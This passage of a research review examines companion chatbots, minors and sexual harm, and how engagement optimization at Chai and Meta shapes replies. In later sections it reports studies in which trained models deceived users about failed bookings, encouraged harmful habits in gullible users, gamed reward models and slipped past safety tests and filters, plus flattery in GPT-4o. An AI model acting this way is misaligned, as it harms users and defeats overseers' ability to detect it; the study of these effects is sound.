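A chatbot could harm a child much as an online groomer does, because the child sees only words on a screen either way. If flattery, pressure and sexual talk cause shame when a stranger types them, the same words could cause it when a program generates them. Radesky and colleagues take this view. They add that teenagers learn what to expect of a partner partly from experience, so an aggressive chatbot could distort those expectations. Hartman goes further and calls chatbots "active perpetrators." In Hartman's experience, young people who spend too long with them become depressed and withdrawn, behave in hypersexual ways and sometimes harm themselves, much like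 children abused by people.

These are clinicians' opinions, backed by little evidence. The study that Radesky and colleagues cite on the effects of grooming concerned human offenders. They also cite the persona test by ParentsTogether Action, which involved no real children and whose harm categories Radesky helped draw up. Hartman sees patients, who are more likely than other children to be unwell, and a depressed teenager may turn to a chatbot because of the depression. The 12-year-old's parents mistook a chatbot for a predator, so its messages must have looked much like a predator's, but that is little evidence of how they affected her.

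Beatrice's story also complicates the idea that only the child's experience matters. The damage began when she learned who had sent the messages and that other people had seen the videos, although the messages themselves had not changed. A child's experience therefore includes her beliefs about the other party. A teenager who knows all along that she is writing with a program has no hidden adult to discover. She may have invented the scene herself, and she can abandon it without anyone coming after her. Maheux and colleagues note that age-appropriate sexual exploration is normal for teenagers, and a chatbot is arguably a safer partner for it than a stranger with a camera. In the Swedish survey, 298 of the 330 students who had sex online with someone they had met online reported no pressure, and the researchers did not count their experiences as abuse.

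This argument is weaker for younger children, who may not be sure what a chatbot is. Radesky and colleagues cite a 2021 study of children aged 6 to 10, in which 46% believed a voice assistant could think, 65% that it could be a friend, and 41% that they could trust it with a secret. *Are AI Chatbots Safe for Kids*, a page of advice for parents, also warns that children's magical thinking can make a chatbot seem almost alive. The argument also fails when the child doesn't control the story, for example when a character continues after a refusal or gives advice about the child's real parents.

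Sexual material can also harm a teenager without anything like grooming. Maheux and colleagues found high rates of explicitly violent sexual role-play in what children typed. If this role-play affects them, pornography may be a better comparison than abuse by a trusted adult.

Neither argument applies to every child. A nine-year-old who thinks a classmate is writing to her is in much the same position as a child deceived by a person, but a 16-year-old who starts a romance scene and drops it the next day is not. A chatbot wrote the replies in both cases, so the difference comes from the child's age, beliefs, attachment and control over the story.

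### What nobody has measured

The direct evidence of sexual harm to minors from chatbots consists mainly of families' allegations, parents' accounts and clinicians' impressions. Surveys add figures but little evidence about effects. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* reports that 60.2% of the 3,466 teenagers surveyed had used a conversational chatbot. Gallagher reports that 47.1% of these users had had at least one harmful experience and that 23.1% had felt manipulated or pressured. These answers don't show whether the teenagers' health suffered. Maheux and colleagues measured no outcomes either. In January 2025, *Erotic AI Chatbots Offer Research Opportunities for the Behavioral Sciences* found no reliable account of the consequences or benefits of sexual chats with AI for users of any age.

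Research on human grooming has a similar gap. *Cybergrooming Victimization Among Young People* reviewed 34 studies, most of which questioned participants only once and so can't show whether distress came before or after the grooming. Ortega-Barón, Machimbarrena and colleagues (2022) also note that very few studies of online solicitation follow young people over time.

Researchers could fill the gap for chatbots by following several thousand children for at least two years, starting before the children first use a companion chatbot. They would need both sides of the chats to see who introduced sexual talk and what happened after a refusal. They would measure depression, trauma symptoms, shame and secrecy at the start and every few months, and ask the children whether they thought of the chatbot as a person. They could then compare children who started sexual role-play themselves, children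 whom a chatbot drew into it, and children who used the same apps without sexual talk. They would also have to account for earlier abuse.

A study could probably find enough participants. The Swedish survey found only 15 victims of purely online abuse among 5,715 students, but 16% of the chatbot users in the keyboard study had engaged in sexual role-play. Ethics would be the harder problem. Researchers can't assign children to sexual conversations at random, and they would have to step in if they saw a child in danger, which would change the results.

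Other study designs avoid part of that problem. Maheux and colleagues suggest varying a chatbot's prompts and features to separate what users start from what the chatbot's design produces, and adults could do this with simulated users. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors also created a natural experiment for anyone who had measured the affected children beforehand.

Prinstein (2025), a psychologist who testified to the US Senate, argued that nobody needs to wait for long-term studies before acting, because decades of research on adolescent development already point to the urgent risks. That research may justify precautions, but lawmakers can't learn from it how large the harm is or which children it affects. AI companies could help answer those questions sooner. Maheux and colleagues think the companies probably already see these patterns in their user data, which can include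 both sides of the conversation.

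## How are companion chatbots optimized for engagement?

Companies can also use their records of users' chats to help decide what a chatbot writes next. Engagement is how much and how often people use a product, and engagement optimization means choosing or training parts of the product to increase engagement. A companion company can optimize the model's replies, the app around them (notifications, memory, paywalls) and the catalog of characters, for example by displaying popular ones more prominently. Chai and Meta have published detailed accounts of how they tuned replies. At most other companies, outsiders can see the app and the catalog but not the training.

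### How Chai scored its replies

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, explain how Chai Research tuned the chatbots in its app, which play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They considered engagement and entertainment the critical property to optimize in a social chatbot. Their main measure was mean conversation length:

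MCL = (|C₁| + |C₂| + … + |Cₘ|) / m

Here m is the number of conversations, and |C| is the number of messages the user sent in conversation C. Three conversations of 4, 10 and 40 messages have a mean length of 18.

Conversation lengths on Chai varied even more. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations had ten messages or fewer, while one in a thousand had more than 5,000. A few very long conversations would have made the average unstable, so the researchers counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. The published gains in length therefore leave out the longest conversations, which matter most for concerns about dependence.

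Chai's larger aim was retention, the share of users still using a product a given number of days after they started. The company usually looked at day 30. Because that takes a month to measure, the researchers first tested each change's effect on conversation length and measured retention only for changes that beat the previous best.

The chatbot was GPT-J, an openly available language model that Chai had trained further on novels and other literature because training on ordinary conversations had made it bland. Some of what a Chai character wrote therefore came from this training on fiction, which took place before any engagement signal was used.

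The engagement signal came in through a reward model, a second model trained to score replies. Chai's was a version of GPT-2, a smaller language model, and it estimated

R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, the conversation so far)

where r is a reply, and y is a label that equals 1 if the reply was engaging and 0 if it was not. Asking people to judge millions of replies would have been slow and expensive, so Chai took the labels from what users did next:

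y = 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after the reply, and y = 0 otherwise.

With K = 2, eight replies in a ten-reply conversation count as engaging and two do not. K = 2 worked better than K = 1, and higher values did not help.

These labels are crude. If a user stops because the bus has arrived, the last reply counts as a failure, while a dull reply early in a long conversation counts as a success. Chance interruptions like the bus should largely even out over millions of examples. But a friendly goodbye regularly comes just before the user stops writing, so it will tend to be labeled a failure however appropriate it was.

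Chai then used best-of-N selection. The chatbot drafted N replies, the reward model scored each one, and the app sent the draft with the highest R(r). This changed which draft users saw without changing the chatbot model itself. Chai normally used four drafts. Using sixteen made conversations about 14% longer but took more computing power and time, and adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

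### A goodbye with four possible replies

Suppose a user writes that it is late and they are going to bed, and the chatbot drafts four harmless replies. The scores in this example are invented.

| Draft reply | Invented probability that the user keeps writing |
|---|---|
| "Good night, sleep well." | 0.10 |
| "Good night! I hope your exam goes brilliantly tomorrow." | 0.15 |
| "What was the best part of your day?" | 0.55 |
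| "Good night. I know a good riddle, if you want one." | 0.60 |

The app sends the riddle. If the scores are accurate, choosing a draft at random would keep the user writing 35% of the time, and always choosing the highest-scoring draft would raise this to 60%. Nobody at the company has written a rule about bedtime, and the app can behave this way even if nobody there has thought about it.

The reward model can only choose among the replies the chatbot drafts. If the chatbot had drafted only the first two, the app would have sent a message wishing the user luck with the exam. The chatbot's earlier training and the character's description still matter because they affect how many clingy messages the reward model has to choose from.

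### What the live tests found

Chai tested the method in A/B tests, randomly assigning users to different versions of its chatbot and comparing what they did. The more data the reward model was trained on, the longer conversations were. With a reward model trained on 24 million examples, they were about 50% longer than without one.

The paper's abstract reports a larger increase, of up to 70%. The largest gain in the results is 54%, and that test also replaced the chatbot with a differently trained version of GPT-J, a change that alone lengthened conversations by 16%. The paper still contains drafting notes and an "X" where some numbers should be, so its exact figures deserve some caution. But nearly all of the comparisons against a chatbot without a reward model show clear gains, many far larger than the stated margins of error.

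The abstract also reports that longer conversations increased retention by more than 30%, but a month-long test of three reward models had different results. Each model was trained to predict something different, and the figures are relative to using no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
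| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations the most produced the smallest increase in retention. A model that predicted whether users would press the button for a different reply hardly lengthened conversations, but it raised retention twice as much. This may be because people press the button when a reply disappoints them, and disappointed users don't come back. Two systems can both be "optimized for engagement" and still reward quite different replies.

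Longer conversations could also earn money directly. Non-paying users could send at most 70 messages a day, and Irvine and colleagues found a spike in conversations of exactly that length. A chatbot that keeps people writing will bring more of them to the limit, where they must pay or stop.

Chai later put more weight on the time users spent. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a follow-up from the company, defines engagement as the average time spent per visiting user. It compares chatbots on both engagement and retention, because the company thought retention might not capture everything it cared about.

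### Training for hearts

Training on a different signal can give a model almost the opposite habit. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, to get "love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using Meta AI in the second week.

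Users gave a heart to only about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get one, then used its scores to train the assistant. Unlike Chai's selection among drafts, this training changed the model itself. They also rewarded the assistant for helpfulness (with a weight of 0.7) and safety (0.3), and varied only the weight on hearts.

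| Weight on hearts | Change in love reactions | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The training led users to give more hearts, but the assistant also wrote "bye" up to four times as often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one sample, it answered a user's greeting with a farewell. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The model had learned to say goodbye because goodbyes earned hearts. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a feature that happens to correlate with good replies.

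In the bedtime example, a reward model trained on hearts might score the exam message at 0.08 and the riddle at 0.04 (invented numbers). The app would then send the exam message and let the user go to sleep. Only the signal has changed, not the drafts or the selection rule. One therefore has to know which user behavior a company rewards, and not only that it trains on user behavior.

Training on heart reactions makes a model say goodbye more often, but that does not make hearts a safe signal. The version trained hardest on them scored 16% lower on helpfulness, and both trained versions scored somewhat lower on safety, although the paper's introduction says that helpfulness and safety held up. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the uses closest to a companion chatbot. The live test counted hearts rather than return visits, so it is unclear whether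 Meta lost any users because of the extra goodbyes.

### Meta's user-made characters

Irvine and colleagues hoped to turn their method into a cycle in which new conversations would keep improving both the chatbot and the reward model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a cycle at Meta, for the characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It states that the models behind these characters are "optimized directly for product engagement metrics."

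The report measures engagement by breadth and depth. Breadth is roughly the share of days in a week on which the average user engages with the characters, and depth is how much people engage if they engage at all. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta released eight new versions of the model and tested each for a week against the previous one. Seven improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

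Meta's engineers based the model's main reward on the choices of trained annotators, who compared two replies and picked the more engaging one. They also trained another model to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes, which is close to Chai's label. But they used it only to help choose training examples, because they had found such signals too easy to game. For instance, users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

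Even the reward model trained on user conversations could be wrong about engagement. It rated the twelfth version above its predecessor about 71% of the time, well above the usual range, yet people engaged slightly less deeply with the new version. Nie and colleagues concluded that the new version had exploited errors in the reward model, and they limited how far later versions could raise the score.

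Meta's scoring method and safety limits both matter for the comparison with grooming. The reinforcement learning stage scores only the next reply to a fixed piece of conversation, so it doesn't directly reward a sequence of steps that succeeds weeks later. Longer-term effects can still influence which models Meta releases, because that decision draws on a week of real behavior. Meta also filters unsafe conversations out of the training data, automatically blocks unsafe messages from users and characters, and releases only models that pass safety tests. Nie and colleagues don't show how well these limits work for teenagers.

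### The app around the replies

A company can raise engagement without training its model. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) in November 2025. One researcher used each app according to a script, before and after paying, and others labeled what they saw in the recordings.

Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users virtual money for opening the app each day, and Linky and Paradot also gave it for switching on notifications. All three assigned levels to the user's relationship with a character, and reaching a new level unlocked features such as greater "intimacy". Replika's character kept a diary of what it had supposedly done and thought while the user was away. The character also appeared in the background of the screens that sold subscriptions.

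Companion apps can also use memory to sell upgrades. Paradot told the tester that it was creating memories, then offered an upgrade when the tester tried to look at them. Character.AI's $9.99-a-month plan includes better memory, according to the Kentucky Attorney General. Users who want a character to remember what they have confided therefore have a reason to pay.

The researchers counted 276 "dark patterns" across the five apps, which are designs that benefit the company at the user's expense, intentionally or not. The total depends heavily on judgment, and many are large "subscribe" buttons and unclear prices, which are common in other apps. The relationship features are more specific to companion apps. They tie the company's income to the user's attachment, and a user can earn rewards just by coming back.

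These features also make individual messages harder to interpret. A message asking a child to return may come from a model that learned to write such messages, or from a timer that sends much the same text to everyone who has been away for a day. The child sees the same thing in both cases, but only the first involves training the model's replies.

### The catalog of characters

Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot let users publish characters and display how much other people use or like them. They also reward users with virtual money for creating more characters and more popular ones. HiWaifu suggests similar characters whenever the user closes a chat. Bookshops also show customers what is popular by displaying bestsellers, and Rauh and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether showing usage numbers manipulates users.

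A catalog can still drift toward whatever keeps people chatting, even if no model learns anything. A character that holds people's attention gains a higher count, which attracts more users, and other authors have a reason to imitate it. Kieserman and colleagues found that popular Character.AI descriptions showed unhealthy attachment twice as often as a random sample. This is consistent with such drift, but it is also consistent with users simply liking these characters, with no help from the platform.

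Popular characters could also influence the model if a company trains it on their conversations. Meta limits this by capping each character at 3% of the conversations it selects for training.

### What is known about particular companies

Reports by Meta's own researchers document its use of engagement signals. There is much less evidence of this for the other companies most often named in this debate.

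Kentucky accuses Character.AI of designing characters to entice children, putting engagement ahead of their wellbeing. The state's Attorney General alleges that the company creates new characters to follow demand and market trends, and that it uses chat content, users' stated ages and session measurements to personalize the product and make money from it. The company also allegedly tracks use by age group, including children under 13. If so, it could have seen how engaged its young users were. But these allegations don't establish that Character.AI trained a model on this data. The complaint also quotes co-founder Noam Shazeer on wanting to launch as fast as possible, which is evidence of haste but doesn't show what the model learned to do.

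Character.AI's public statements don't settle how it trained its models. It told *60 Minutes* that it has "always prioritized safety for all users", which the complaint quotes and calls deceptive. That statement disputes the accusation about the company's priorities but doesn't address training. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), published on October 12, the company announced that it had filed for bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer under court supervision. It said that a "safe and engaging experience" remained a top priority. The app is still running but will close if no suitable bid arrives, so the records that could settle the question may soon change hands or become harder to obtain.

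Replika's daily rewards, levels and diary are documented, and some reviewers complained that sexual messages led to a request for payment. This doesn't show how the company trains the model that writes the replies. Nie and colleagues describe the methods of both Replika and Character.AI as opaque. They work for a competitor, though it has published its own method.

PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies in the farewell study, but that result doesn't show whether the company trained its model to keep users writing. The California mother's suit against PolyBuzz's maker alleges a defective product, but the reported allegations don't identify a training signal either.

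OpenAI's case differs because the known problem concerns users' approval, not the time they spend. Nie and colleagues compare the flattery that thumbs-up data encouraged in their own tests to a sycophancy problem that OpenAI had identified in ChatGPT. A model can learn to flatter because users rate flattery highly, even if nobody measures how long they stay. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether OpenAI also rewards long conversations or frequent visits.

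To find out what any of these companies optimized, an outsider would need to see how it labeled replies for training, how much weight it gave each signal, and which measurements it used to decide whether to release a new version.

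## Can optimizing for engagement produce grooming-like behavior?

A company could end up with a chatbot that flatters children, encourages secrets and turns them against their parents even if nobody there wanted it. Flattery makes a conversation more pleasant, secrecy makes a parent less likely to end it, and a child who has grown distant from her parents has fewer other people to talk to. These behaviors can lengthen use, so a company that keeps whatever lengthens use may keep them. The argument works well for behavior that lengthens use within a few messages, but is much weaker for a plan that takes weeks to do so.

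### What a secret is worth

Suppose a child uses a companion chatbot every day until a parent finds out and stops it, and the chance of this happening is the same each day. If that chance is p, the use lasts 1/p days on average. The table uses invented values of p to compare a child who is open about the app with one who hides it.

| | Open about the app | Hides the app |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's daily chance of ending the use | 5% | 2% |
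| Average length of use | 20 days | 50 days |
| Chance of still using the app after 30 days | 21% | 55% |
| Average length if the child also has a 5% daily chance of losing interest | about 10 days | about 14 days |

The benefit is much smaller in the last row because a child who would soon have lost interest anyway adds little to an app's engagement figures by hiding their use of it. Secrecy therefore increases engagement most when the child is already attached.

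The calculation shows only that secrecy could be valuable to a company. A chatbot would learn to encourage secrecy only if it sometimes did so already, if this changed children's behavior, and if the company's measurements captured the change. Characters in the persona test did suggest keeping secrets from parents. But the children in the lawsuits mostly hid the app without any recorded request from a chatbot, so a request may have little additional effect. Whether a company's measurements would capture that effect depends on how long a period they cover.

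### Do warmth and romance keep people coming back?

The argument also assumes that people return to a chatbot that behaves as if it wants a relationship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomized trial. The researchers made warmer and colder versions of one of Meta's Llama models by adjusting its internal calculations. The warmer versions joked, expressed feelings and talked about themselves more. Each of 2,028 British adults had a short conversation with one version every weekday for four weeks.

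In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people's sadness at parting grew over the month, and faster with the warm versions. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. People who had talked to a warm version also ended the month more interested in AI companionship.

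These results support the argument, with some limits. The warmest version was less appealing than a moderately warm one, so optimization would not necessarily push a chatbot toward ever more intense declarations of love. All the participants were adults, and they followed a fixed schedule, so the trial measured what they wanted but not how long they would have stayed.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as it did after other messages. This correlation doesn't show that romance prolonged the conversations, because people who were already inclined to chat for a long time may also have been more likely to turn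 romantic.

Products can also form habits without offering a relationship. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. A follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming. A company that wants daily use could therefore get it from a good puzzle, so optimizing for engagement need not lead to emotional dependence.

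### An experiment with simulated users

The best evidence that a model can learn harmful tactics from users' reactions comes from simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Another language model played the user and scored each reply from 1 to 10. They treated the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as if users had given them a thumbs-up, and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs-down. They trained the model on both groups, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

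They did this in four settings, which differed in what the user wanted.

| Setting | What the user wanted | What the model learned to do | Replies per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit | 1 |
| Booking help | A ticket or reservation, though the booking tool always failed | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it | 2 |
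| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it | 2 |
| Politics | Agreement with an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion | 1 |

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has more than three times as many parameters as the first model tested. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming", or getting good feedback from users in ways that harm or deceive them.

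In one therapy conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling habit wanted reassurance about stealing medication from work to sell. The trained model praised the plan and explained how to avoid notice. So a model can learn to help users hide things even when training rewards only their approval. It didn't need to learn that hiding the theft would bring more conversations later.

None of the settings involved a companion chatbot, a child or sexual talk, and the feedback was user ratings rather than how long users stayed. Williams and colleagues argue that imperfect feedback causes the behavior, whatever the training method. Whether a user keeps writing is also imperfect feedback, because she may continue when a reply has upset her. In the farewell study by De Freitas and colleagues, anger was one of the main reasons people stayed.

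### How the model found the gullible users

Not everyone with a harmful habit would reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so in further runs of the therapy setting, the researchers made only some of the users respond this way. The model received a note with each user's message, and for these users the note hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users were independent and rewarded good advice.

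Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while still giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It could also identify gullible users without being told who they were. In one variation, the notes on the two groups differed only in the user's favorite color, and the model learned to behave badly toward people who liked red. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

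This partly resembles the selection step of grooming, in which offenders look for children who are likely to respond. The model learned which users would respond and reserved its harmful behavior for them, but it didn't choose whom to talk to. The favorite-color result also means that a cue correlated with high scores was enough, without any concept of vulnerability. The experiment didn't test the other half of selection, which is finding a child whom few adults protect.

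A companion chatbot that learned in the same way might treat a lonely child differently from a more confident one, though it would not seek out lonely children. Testers who posed only as confident children could miss this, and an average over all users could hide it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the models that Williams and colleagues trained. They showed no difference between the original model and the version trained with 2% gullible users.

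### Why some of the fixes backfired

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer while it kept encouraging gullible users.

They also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had worked and began to subtly discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter had removed the false claims but often missed the discouragement, which also avoided bad ratings. A companion company that filtered out direct requests for secrecy might likewise end up with a chatbot that drops gentler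 hints that parents wouldn't understand.

### How far simulated users resemble real ones

Simulated users may reward a chatbot for things that real people would dislike. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared conversations between models and real people with conversations in which another model played the user. The simulated users flattered more and sought a relationship more from the start. In the human conversations, sycophancy on one side encouraged it on the other, but simulated users did not reproduce this pattern. Such differences may grow as a conversation gets longer, which is a serious problem for simulating months of companionship.

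Williams and colleagues accept that parts of their settings are unrealistic, such as booking tools that always fail. They argue that if even a small minority of real users resemble the gullible ones in these settings, training will lead the model to target them. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many such people exist or whether a company's data contains enough of them to have this effect.

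Kirk and colleagues set a model's warmth themselves and measured how real people responded, while Williams and colleagues let training change the model but used simulated users. Neither these studies nor later work shows what a companion chatbot learns when it is rewarded for the time real users spend with it. Meta's experiment with heart reactions comes closer because real users' reactions taught an assistant to say goodbye more often, but the assistant was not a companion.

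### Can a short-sighted reward produce a long plan?

The conversations in these simulations were only one or two replies long. Grooming can take weeks, and an offender may do something with no immediate benefit, such as spending an evening helping with homework, to gain something later. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was so unstable that harmful behavior didn't rise significantly above the level in the shorter runs. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, so the result is only weak evidence that chatbots can't learn longer plans.

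The training label is a more basic obstacle. Chai's reward model, described earlier, learned to predict whether a user would send at least two more messages after a reply. Suppose a character asks a girl not to tell her mother about the app, and this delays her mother finding out by three weeks. The label records only whether the girl keeps writing just after the request, so the delay doesn't affect it.

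Flattery, questions, and agreement with an angry teenager can all increase engagement immediately. A model could learn to criticize parents because angry teenagers reply to such messages. If a teenager later grows apart from her parents and uses the app more, the company benefits from a result that the training never rewarded. Behaviors that each increase engagement immediately can look planned when taken together.

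Gradual escalation could arise in this way too. A reward model like Chai's scores a reply based on the conversation so far, so it can learn to score a romantic line higher after an hour of affection than as an opening. Each slightly more intimate message would then earn its own reward. But this training doesn't reward holding back sexual talk today to build more trust by next month. If sexual talk gets quick replies, it should come early, as it did for many Replika users who complained of advances within a few messages. This kind of training therefore explains early sexual advances better than it explains patient grooming.

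Besides repeating what has worked, a model might act on its beliefs about what its scorer rewards, which is called reward-seeking. To study this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of the scorer's preferences, then compared what the copies did.

They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, saved at different points in one training run. In one coding task, the model had promised to be honest but could finish only by breaking that promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the scorer favored finished tasks, and 9% if it had learned that the scorer favored honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. What the model had learned about the scorer affected its behavior more as training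 went on.

Feedback gaming doesn't require reward-seeking, since a model can repeat a habit that earned high scores without representing the scorer. Højmark and colleagues tested coding and honesty tasks, not companionship, so it is unknown whether any companion chatbot seeks reward. If one did, it would aim at whatever it believed would score well. It would have a reason to plan for next month if it believed that was a user's return after 30 days, but not if it believed it was two more messages.

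### Selection among versions of the product

Companies also choose which version of a model to release, and this choice can reflect effects that take longer to appear. Suppose one user in ten is a child whose parent might step in, and a new version encourages secrecy, which lowers the daily chance of a parent doing so from 5% to 2%. If these children leave only when a parent steps in, the share still using the app after 30 days rises from 21% to 55%. If nothing else changes, that adds about three percentage points to the app's overall retention. A company that compared the two versions for a month would probably notice the gain and keep the new one, and it might never learn that secrecy was the reason.

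Something similar happened with flattery in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after users complained that it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before a launch, the company also tries a new model on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, preferences and usage patterns. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of good results with users.

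The ratings were only one cause. OpenAI says that several changes together weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). Still, the episode shows that a company can choose a version because users respond well to it and get a harmful trait with it. This trait was obvious enough that users complained within days, but a slight increase in secrecy among a minority of young users would be much harder to see.

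In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is sensible if the company actually measures satisfaction. If a companion company measured 30-day retention instead, a longer horizon could make the problem worse, because a secret between the chatbot and the user can keep the user coming back, an effect that would be missed by a label on a two-message exchange.

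However, selection among versions is a slow way to arrive at a particular tactic. Meta released a new version of its character model about once a month, while a reward model can learn from millions of replies. Each version also differs from the last in many ways, so a company would keep a chatbot's habit of suggesting secrecy only if the habit happened to appear in a version that did better overall.

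### Selection among characters

A catalog of characters offers far more to choose from. In Kieserman and colleagues' random sample from Character.AI, the median character had 796 message exchanges, compared with almost 29 million in the popular group. Popularity builds up over months, so a character could become more popular by keeping individual users for a long time, even if no label recorded why they stayed.

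Popular characters were more often possessive, as described earlier, and more often violent or abusive (22% against 12%). But the total number of exchanges doesn't distinguish a character that keeps a few users for months from one that millions try for five minutes. The published categories also don't cover secrecy or hostility to parents. Researchers could test for selection by checking whether, within one genre such as school romances, characters that encourage secrets keep individual users longer.

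### Other explanations

Even if engagement optimization can produce some of these behaviors, they may have other causes in a given chat. The table lists the main possible causes, with an observation that would point to each.

| Possible cause | Observation that would point to it | What it explains best |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement optimization | The behavior increases after engagement training, most of all with users whom it keeps writing | Trust-building, pleas to stay, a partial form of selection |
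| Romance fiction | A model never trained on engagement does the same in romantic scenes | Desensitization, secrecy within a story |
| The character's author | The behavior follows the description to a different model and disappears when the description changes | Private settings within a story, possessiveness |
| Sycophancy | The chatbot praises parents to a child who praises them and criticizes them to a child who complains | Flattery, isolation from parents |
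| Following the child's lead | The subject never comes up unless the child raises it | Sexual talk that the child began |

A model trained on many love stories can produce a confession, a secret and a jealous scene without being rewarded for engagement. Kieserman and colleagues point out that unequal power, which is common among popular characters, is also a familiar device in romantic fiction. One Reddit user in their study suspected that the models had learned from fan fiction in which consent is doubtful. Fiction explains a gradual build-up especially well, because a story needs one, but it is a poorer explanation for messages about the child's real parents or for advances in the first few lines.

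*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI. One woman chose a user-made Character.AI character from a book she didn't know. It seemed like a gentleman at first, but later it insulted her, objected to her clothes, and threatened suicide when she tried to leave. This looks like a gradual change of tactics, but the character in the book had a mental illness, so the chatbot may have been following the book.

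A character's author can also write a predator on purpose. Kieserman and colleagues found a character whose description called it a pedophile and reported it to Character.AI, but the company had not removed it several months later. Authors on that platform also write the greeting, so a private meeting or a declaration of love in the opening line is not evidence of what the model has learned. But authors don't fully control what the character says after that, as the test by Garcia's lawyers showed.

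**Sycophancy** is the best explanation for much of the criticism of parents. J.F. complained first, and the chatbot agreed and went further. A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study had a milder experience. When her parents didn't support her going to a concert, her companion said they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stay by her side even if other people didn't understand. If she had agreed with her parents, a sycophantic chatbot would presumably have agreed with them too.

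Sycophancy is only partly a separate explanation from optimization. Training on simulated users' ratings made a model more sycophantic, and users' ratings appear to have contributed to the same problem in ChatGPT. Those ratings measured approval, though, while a companion company may reward time spent with the chatbot. If a child speaks well of her parents, a chatbot trained for approval should agree with her. A chatbot trained for engagement might cast doubt on them anyway, if distance from parents lengthens use and the training can detect this. None of the quoted messages in J.F.'s case can distinguish between these explanations, because he was already angry.

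**Following the child's lead.** Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages. This fits the keyboard study, in which many children typed sexual role-play themselves. Following a user's lead differs from sycophancy because the chatbot can continue a scene without agreeing with an opinion. It can do this without having a plan or being rewarded for engagement.

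Following the user's lead or opinions can't explain advances that the user didn't invite. A woman who used the companion app Maoxiang told Chen and Hiniker that her companion turned every topic into something sexual and carried on after she objected. A companion that followed her lead or opinions would have stopped. Fiction, the character's set-up and training for engagement remain possible explanations. Rauh and colleagues suggest that erotic content may be a tactic for increasing engagement, but the presence of such content alone doesn't show that the company chose it for that reason.

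### Telling the causes apart

These causes can also combine. An author may write a jealous boyfriend character, the model may supply lines it learned from fiction, and engagement training may then favor the most insistent ones. Transcripts alone will rarely show how much each cause contributed. W. Bradley Knox, a researcher interviewed in Sony AI's *Studying the Risks and Benefits of AI Companions*, argues that harm from companions is a question of cause and effect, and that designers can test whether changing a trait reduces it.

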